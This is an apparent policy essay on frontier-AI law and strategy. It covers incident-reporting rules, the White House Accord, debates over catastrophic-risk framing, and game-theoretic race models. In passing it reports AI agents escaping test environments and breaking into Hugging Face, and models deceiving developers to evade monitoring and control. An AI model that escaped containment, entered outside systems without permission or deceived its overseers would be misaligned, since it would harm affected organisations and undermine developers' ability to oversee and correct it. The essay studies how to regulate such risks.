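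New York now uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment replaced an earlier test based on compute. The threshold is $500 million a year, counting affiliated companies. This spares small firms those duties, but a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a very capable model and stay below the threshold.

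Competition can also lead a company to withdraw its promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if one company stops and its rivals do not, the most capable systems may end up with whoever is least careful. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners on safety in a close race, so the pledge no longer applies when it is most needed.

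New York's law would not have prevented the change. It requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but lets the developer change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would at least learn that the developer had dropped a promise. To make such a promise binding, a legislature would have to write the trigger and the consequence into law, which would bind all domestic competitors equally but not foreign ones.

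### What existing laws and the White House Accord require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the Act with the laws of California and New York because they all generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

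California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two.

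| Measure | Incident reports | Outside check | Long-term risks it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The Commission can evaluate models | Systemic risks; a voluntary code names loss of control |
| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days | No required audit | Catastrophic misuse and evasion of control |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | No required audit | Same as California |
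| Illinois, SB 315 | Within 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | Same as California |
| White House Accord | None to government | Auditor or evaluator working with the company | Dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking |

The three state laws explicitly mention loss of control. New York, for example, counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a possible source of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Loss of control is a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is also reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

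The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met this definition, since it injured nobody, did modest damage and showed few signs of deception aimed at humans. A law that applies only after injuries will exclude many of the near misses from which regulators could learn most. An adviser drafting a similar law could add a duty to report whenever a model escapes its test environment or enters an outside system without permission, however small the damage.

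A less prominent clause in New York's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This covers the period before release, when an AI system may already be doing research inside the company. The public can't obtain these summaries through freedom-of-information requests, which may encourage developers to be candid but leaves scrutiny to the officials who read them.

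Lawmakers weakened New York's law before finalizing it. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text lowered these penalties but kept the 72-hour deadline, which is far stricter than California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

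Illinois went further on audits. The pre-signing text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies covered by the audit rule, since they must earn over $500 million a year. The audit examines only the company's internal controls and whether it has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

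The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (a term the government uses loosely) is a two-page voluntary agreement from 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to monitor them, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. They also agree to ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways, which addresses the summer's incidents more directly than the state laws do. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal penalty, and any signatory can leave under competitive pressure, much as Anthropic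 changed its own policy. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Federal policy has moved only slightly beyond this. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks for government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in a draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites the consultant Craig McDonogh, who said that Trump had put off signing the 90-day version after industry pushback. A month may be enough to find a flaw but leaves little time to correct it. A review tied to release can also come after a company has used the model internally.

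Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July, the bill would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the start of December. None of the measures in the table singles out recursive self-improvement, although it is the process most likely to shorten a government's time to react.

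The dispute over state AI laws affects which policy options remain open. Technology companies want one national standard because conflicting state rules raise costs, especially for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a proposed federal clause that would block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum that states may exceed would let them keep making rules, but companies would still face different rules across states.

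### What preparing for superintelligence would add

These laws deal mainly with accidents and misuse. Bostrom and colleagues ask how policy should shift if superintelligence is coming, and much of what they recommend is missing from current law.

Their first group, efficiency, aims to make the total benefit large and avoid destroying it. It includes cautious development and good safety techniques, but also fast progress, because people alive now would like to share in the gains. For a law like New York's, this favours cheap safety tests over blanket delays. It also favours a standby power to intervene, because Bostrom and colleagues want "conditional stabilization", the ability to take drastic measures in time if a failure of coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. Their examples include intensive global surveillance and strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. Many people would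 consider those measures catastrophic too, so a law that creates emergency powers needs firm limits on who can use them and for how long.

Allocation is about who benefits from advanced AI and who bears the risk. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the danger from superintelligence, so fairness entitles her to some of the benefit. They also expect that great wealth would make it easier to be generous. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. A domestic law could provide for a levy on AI profits that starts only if those profits pass a stated share of national income, and it would cost almost nothing until then. Allocation also includes protection against sudden concentrations of wealth and power, which the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk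 leaves out.

The considerations about population concern the AI systems themselves. If some digital minds can suffer, a developer could mistreat vast numbers of them without noticing, perhaps during training, when it may create and discard many versions of a system. A law could require safety frameworks to assess this risk too. Digital minds could also copy themselves quickly, so if a country gave each one a vote, they could outnumber its human voters. This group of considerations provides the weakest case for legislating today, since nobody knows whether such minds will exist, but research on how to recognise them would be a modest way to prepare.

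The last group, process, concerns how governments decide. Bostrom and colleagues want decision-makers with technical understanding, the capacity to act quickly, and rules that can adapt. In New York, this could mean letting the new office update the 10²⁶ threshold within weeks, subject to later approval by the legislature. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that a government might instead slow development until ordinary decision-making can keep up. The choice is partly about legitimacy, because an agency that can rewrite its rules in weeks leaves voters, courts and companies little time to object.

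## Advising policymakers who disagree about the future

A legislature that votes on any of these measures will include some members who expect superintelligence within three years and others who find the idea absurd. An adviser can't settle that disagreement before the vote, but may not need to.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

In constitutional law, an "incompletely theorized agreement" is a decision people settle on while still disagreeing about the principles behind it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested that researchers who worry about near-term AI risks and those who worry about long-term ones could cooperate in this way. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent, since governments with very different beliefs about where rights come from agreed on a list of them.

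Stix and Maas set two conditions for their proposal. The underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because decisive evidence won't arrive soon or because people lack the time to reason it through. The parties must also share a practical problem that needs urgent attention. Disputes over AI forecasts clearly meet the first condition, but some politicians would deny that AI meets the second. After a wave of public warnings in September 2026, John Thune, the Republican leader in the US Senate, saw no urgency in passing an AI bill, according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). Stix and Maas admit that their proposal assumes AI issues are urgent, so it is of little use to someone who shares Thune's view.

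They also argue from history that experts have more influence when they act together. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped create the conditions for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. By contrast, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, which reduced their field to a caricature. These cases illustrate the claim but do not prove it, since governments had other reasons to sign the treaty.

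Stix and Maas offer four candidates for agreement on AI:

- norms for researchers whose published work others could misuse
- international regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation
- limits on opaque systems that steer what citizens see and do

In the last case, people worried about present-day surveillance and manipulation could vote for the same transparency rule as people worried about "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones.

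Such an agreement is brittle because the parties have never examined where their agreement ends, and a change in AI could suddenly divide them. The agreement may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas consider vagueness the worst failure. If the parties agree only that companies should develop AI "responsibly", they hide their conflict and still have no policy. A certification scheme with named safety tests is specific enough to show whether they agree.

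### Where supporters of incident reporting would part

People whose forecasts about AI differ by fifty years can support the same policy for reasons that don't depend on those forecasts. For example, a bill might require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public agency within 72 hours. A consumer advocate might support it because people harmed by a faulty product seldom know that others have had the same trouble. A security official might support it in order to hear about an attack on one company before the attackers try the next. A person worried about loss of control might support it because they think small containment failures are the best available evidence of how a large one might begin.

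They would part when the drafter has to define a "serious incident", and again over what happens to the reports.

| Drafting question | Consumer advocate | Security official | Person worried about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers report? | Harm to the public, including discrimination | Break-ins, stolen weights and use by attackers | Escapes and deception in internal tests, even if harmless |
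| Who sees the reports? | Everyone | A few officials, until someone fixes the flaw | Safety staff in government and at other developers |
| What should follow? | Compensation or a recall | A warning to likely targets | An order to stop the system, if necessary |

The drafter can write a definition that includes both harm and containment failures. It would then cover near misses such as the agents' message board at OpenAI, which a definition limited to harm would leave out, as well as a lending system that turns away qualified applicants, which involves no containment failure. The drafter can also let the agency delay publication of security flaws. These provisions would make the bill longer.

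The last row is harder to settle. In *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece in The Progressive, a university student complained that California makes companies report catastrophes but gives no government body the power to act on the reports. Many people who want the information would oppose that power. On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" for a system that goes wrong. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, and RedState quotes Paul as calling it "crazy to get on the floor one day and regulate an entire industry". An adviser who wants incident reporting soon might therefore put shutdown powers in a separate bill.

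Even a well-drafted agreement can break down over money, a weakness that Stix and Maas do not list. The agency might be able to investigate 200 reports a year but receive 3,000 about harm to consumers and 40 about containment failures. If it ranks reports by the number of people already hurt, it may never reach the 40, but if it ranks them by the worst possible outcome, it will investigate those first and have 160 investigations left for the other 3,000. Since no ranking is neutral, a legislature could reserve a share of investigations for each kind of report, so that the agreement's supporters argue about priorities before the agency opens, and review the shares after two years.

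### The charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics would object to reserving anything for hypothetical catastrophes. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied in a statement for the research institute DAIR (2023) that the letter ignored harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" also shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

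Alex Hanna and Bender made a similar case in Scientific American, listing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused corporate labs of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention" to imaginary scenarios.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists weigh them. They argue that once an analyst counts all future people, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present concern, including human rights violations. The longtermist method then always overrides the other side's concerns, so no real compromise is possible. This is a serious objection to Stix and Maas's proposal, but it applies only to people who count distant generations this way. Shulman and Thornley's calculation, for example, leaves distant generations out. Müller and Spielkamp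 would still object that cost-benefit analysis cannot properly account for rights.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* joined the critics and urged people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday". The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction therefore has to show that it is extremely unlikely, and Price doubted that *Nature* had the expertise to do so. He considered the objection that this principle would let any sufficiently lurid story block any technology, and replied that experts give probabilities for an AI disaster that are far from tiny. His principle is a good reason to keep studying the risk, but it doesn't determine how a parliament should divide its time.

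In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim that attention to AI's existential risks distracts from its immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

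The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.12 (0.22) |
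| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37), Study 2 | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051), Study 2 | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to present harms. Months of such coverage could have a different effect, and the experiments took place two years before the break-ins of 2026. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

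Surveys of public attitudes don't show how legislators spend their time. A survey participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The evidence about legislatures is anecdotal and mixed. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have sponsored bills on both kinds of risk. According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), the bill of theirs most likely to become law, as of April, was one that would ban AI companions for minors, which is a present concern.

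California gives the critics more support. The Nation (2024) counted over 50 AI bills there that year, many about present risks, but KQED found that some of the narrower bills got far less publicity than SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic harms. Concern for other harms may also have helped to defeat SB 1047. Members of Congress lobbied against the bill, and Wiener accused them of "bad-faith whataboutism", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The governor vetoed it.

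Lobbying, rather than talk of catastrophe, could explain the neglect of present harms. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, reports that Colorado removed a ban on algorithmic discrimination from its AI law after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken it. To test whether talk of catastrophe distracts policymakers from present harms, a researcher would have to count hearings, staff and amendments before and after a surge in such talk, and account for lobbying.

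### What overconfidence has cost

Officials have suffered from both false reassurance and false alarm. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Thiokol first recommended a delay, but NASA officials attacked the recommendation and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members. As Price recounts, NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

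Price recognises that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed the system they were worried about, whereas leading AI scientists are on both sides of the argument over extinction. The *Challenger* disaster shows the danger of treating a safety target as an estimate, but it is not evidence that the pessimists are right about AI.

The false alarm came ten years earlier, in February 1976, when a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base, and killed one. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year. President Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole population, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and in December the government suspended the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome,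 which can cause paralysis. Later research put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

A pandemic was a real possibility, and preparing for one was reasonable. The error was presenting a possibility as a projection. With a more honest estimate, the government might have made the vaccine and stored it in case the virus spread beyond the base.

### What a briefing should contain

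A campaigner can choose whichever message moves people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and communications groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health because warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. But an adviser who presents a measure against loss of control over AI as a jobs policy will mislead the official and probably lose their trust once drafting begins.

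A probability in a briefing needs an event, a date and a source. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, supported him and put the chance that AI could cause human extinction above 10% (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*). An adviser who passes on Hubinger's figure should explain that it is one person's judgement, ask what period it covers, and include other experts' estimates. Müller and Spielkamp rightly object that such numbers come from polling people rather than observing how often something happens. But a phrase such as "cannot be ruled out" is no better, since it could mean one in ten or one in a million.

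The briefing should also separate observations from projections. It should label the claim that 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face as an observation, and the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 as a projection. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* describes how news of the year's break-ins fed public panic based on the false belief that companies had already built superintelligence. Explanations need a separate label. Investigators inferred the agents' motives from recorded reasoning, so those motives are less certain than the break-in.

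Advisers should disclose their interests because readers will guess at them anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development, critics see hypocrisy or marketing. Non-profit funders have interests too. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with long-term AI risk, paid for a fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Heinrich helped lead the Senate's work on AI. Stix and Maas offer a modest example of disclosure in their footnotes, which state who funded Maas and that Stix was then coordinating an expert group for the European Commission. An adviser's interest is a reason to check a claim, not to dismiss it. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers might have done better to examine the Thiokol engineers' data than to scorn their advice.

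Finally, advisers should write down in advance what would change their recommendation. Someone who recommends a legal power to halt training might promise to reconsider if, at the end of 2027, OpenAI's agents still complete fewer than 40% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help and no developer has reported another escape from a test environment. The completion rate, which was 35% in October 2026, would need to be measured on a fixed set of tasks. Developers would also need to have a duty to report escapes, because otherwise an absence of reports could mean either that no agents escaped or that companies did not disclose the escapes.

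## Working out what kind of contest two rival states are in

To judge what a domestic slowdown would achieve, an adviser has to predict how a rival state will respond. Many analysts do this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

Most of the argument is about whether the race to advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. A government that confuses the two may try to reassure a rival that would race anyway, or threaten one that would have held back if reassured.

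### Payoff tables and stable outcomes

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a simple model of the race. Two countries choose simultaneously between developing AGI carefully and racing, which is faster but neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, an outcome worth A to that country and B to the other. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of building it first. If only one races, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country races, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

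Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20, x is 25% and c is 10. If both countries hold back, each expects the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. If Country 1 races alone, it has a 75% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of 20. Its expected payoff is then 80, or 70 after subtracting the cost c. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
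| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is stable here, because a country that stopped alone would fall from 50 to 30. Mutual restraint is not, because either country could raise its payoff from 60 to 70 by racing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 50 when mutual restraint would have given each 60.

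If the cost of racing is 30 instead of 10, the table changes.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1 races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

The contest is now a trust dilemma, because mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. If both countries are holding back, one that started racing alone would fall from 60 to 50. If both are racing, one that stopped alone would fall from 30 to 10.

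In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by racing, before accounting for the danger. In the example, racing raises its chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the expected gain is 20. If c is larger than 20, the game is a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues do not claim to know which side is larger, although their title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma.

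### What each game requires of policy

In a prisoner's dilemma, a policy has to change the payoffs, because reliable information about the rival is not enough. Even if Country 1 could inspect every data centre in Country 2 and knew that its rival was holding back, Country 1 would still gain 10 by racing.

If other governments imposed a penalty of 15 on any country that raced, a lone racer in the first table would get 55, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. But if both raced, each would get 35, while a country that stopped alone would get 30. The penalty would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Only a penalty above 20 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Any penalty would also have to take effect before the race ended, since sanctions might have little effect on a country that already had superintelligence.

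Governments could instead reduce the difference between winning and losing. If the winner handed 25 of its gains to the loser, coming first would be worth 75 and coming second 45. A country would then gain 7.5 by racing, less than the 10 it would give up to race. But the loser could not force the winner to hand over the 25.

Voluntary pauses do not change these payoffs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point with a model in which countries choose when to deploy AGI. A country may race even when it expects racing to leave it worse off, as long as leading looks better than following.

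In a trust dilemma, even imperfect evidence that the rival is holding back can be enough for a country to hold back too, because neither would gain by racing alone. In the second table, Country 1 should hold back if it thinks the chance that Country 2 will hold back is above two-thirds. Below that, the risk of being the only one to stop outweighs the benefit of mutual restraint, so two countries that both want restraint may race because each doubts the other.

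### The case that states are in a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any treaty to limit superintelligence would be unstable. He wrote that a government alarmed enough to take safety seriously would also realise that falling months behind could leave it behind permanently. The commentator Hunter Ash later contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation deters others from using theirs. Ash argued that building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, so a state that held back could not retaliate against one that didn't. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

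Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the rivalry into a formula. Country i's security is:

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψ × mⱼ

Here mᵢ is the country's own AI capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ (psi) measures how much the rival's capability hurts the country. If safety work slows progress, each country can raise its security by cutting that work to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma.

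The formula alone doesn't establish that. Suppose racing gives a country a capability of 3 and careful work gives it 2. If ψ is 0.5, two racing countries each have a security of 1.5 and two careful ones have 1, so both prefer the race and there is no dilemma. Mutual racing leaves both worse off only when ψ is above 1, meaning that a country minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. The formula also has no term for loss of control. Catalini and colleagues discuss that danger at length elsewhere, but they leave it out of this calculation because they expect governments to treat defeat by a rival as immediate and misaligned AI as a problem for later. That may be how some governments think, but it doesn't show that they would still race if they took loss of control seriously.

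### The case that states are in a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect racing to be extremely dangerous.

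Their first reason is the risk of war, since a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres before the project was finished. The second is loss of control, since a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own developer if it escaped. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. The third is that the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions.

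If leaders accept this, they would rather hold back together than race. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.) A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

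They distinguish two ways of creating that confidence. A commitment device, such as a public promise, lowers the payoff from racing for the state that makes it. They doubt that any realistic promise could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. Verification doesn't change the payoffs but makes a breach visible, so neither state can expect to race unnoticed. They argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because the required confidence is always below certainty.

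That conclusion depends heavily on their numbers. They expect the required confidence to fall as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to mutual racing, but that confidence also depends on how tempting it is to race alone. If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged, a state would need to be 91% sure that its rival would show restraint.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that two states could establish trust by showing each other that they are rational. This is too optimistic, since a rational state in a trust dilemma races if it expects its rival to race. Their third danger may not deter the people who make the decision, because a leader who expects to control the system might welcome the extra power at home.

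A reply to Ash appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher. In its main model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and a side that builds alone certainly gets there first. Restraint is then stable if the chance of catastrophe is above:

1 ÷ (1 + how many times worse catastrophe is than victory is good)

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

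This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to come second, because a state can't come second if nobody builds. In this model, fear of losing therefore can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make a state need more reassurance. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good and has a 20% chance of happening. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should hold back once it is 44% sure that its rival will too. If defeat is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% sure. On this view, Aschenbrenner's warning about falling behind is a reason for strict verification.

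*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding catastrophic risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is therefore more about how large the danger is relative to the prize than about logic.

### A model that contains both games

That comparison is the centre of the model proposed by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model has five variables:

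- The capability gap, Δ (delta), is the leader's advantage in compute, research and economic size, combined into one number. It is 0 for equal states.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and coming second to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them caused it. Each gets a payoff of −C. If W is 1 and C is 2, falling from second place into catastrophe is twice as bad as falling from first place to second.
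- Uncertainty, σ (sigma), determines how loosely the capability gap predicts the winner.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that a state keeps control of the superintelligence it builds. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% for equal states and rises with the gap, Δ. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^k, where k = (1 − s) ÷ σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, k is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. If two states are equal and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

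A state compares its expected payoff from racing with its expected payoff from pausing. Roussel and colleagues work out how large C must be before pausing is better:

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if its rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | W(1 − e^(−k))(1 − P) ÷ (1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^k − 1)(1 − P) ÷ (1 − s) − 1 |
| Follower | W(1 − e^(−k))P ÷ (1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^k − 1)P ÷ (1 − s) − 1 |

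For equal states with W at 1, the term W ÷ (1 − s) is 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.67. The term 1 − e^(−1.5) is 0.777, and P is 0.5. Multiplying the three gives 2.59, and subtracting 1 gives a first threshold of about 1.6. The same method gives 8.9 for the second.

Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption", and between equal states it is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in "Trust", each state does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, in "Safe Harmony", each state pauses even if its rival races, because adding its own 15% risk would be worse than probably losing.

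The trust required varies greatly within the middle range. At a C of 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. At 3 the figure is 48%, and at 6 it is 13%. Moderately dangerous AI would therefore require much stricter verification than extremely dangerous AI.

The next table shows the formulas' results under other assumptions. Unless otherwise noted, the states are equal, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and s is 0.85.

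| Assumption | State | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if its rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Either | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7 | Either | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | Either | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Capability gap of 0.2 | Leader | Any cost | 1.35 |
| Capability gap of 0.2 | Follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

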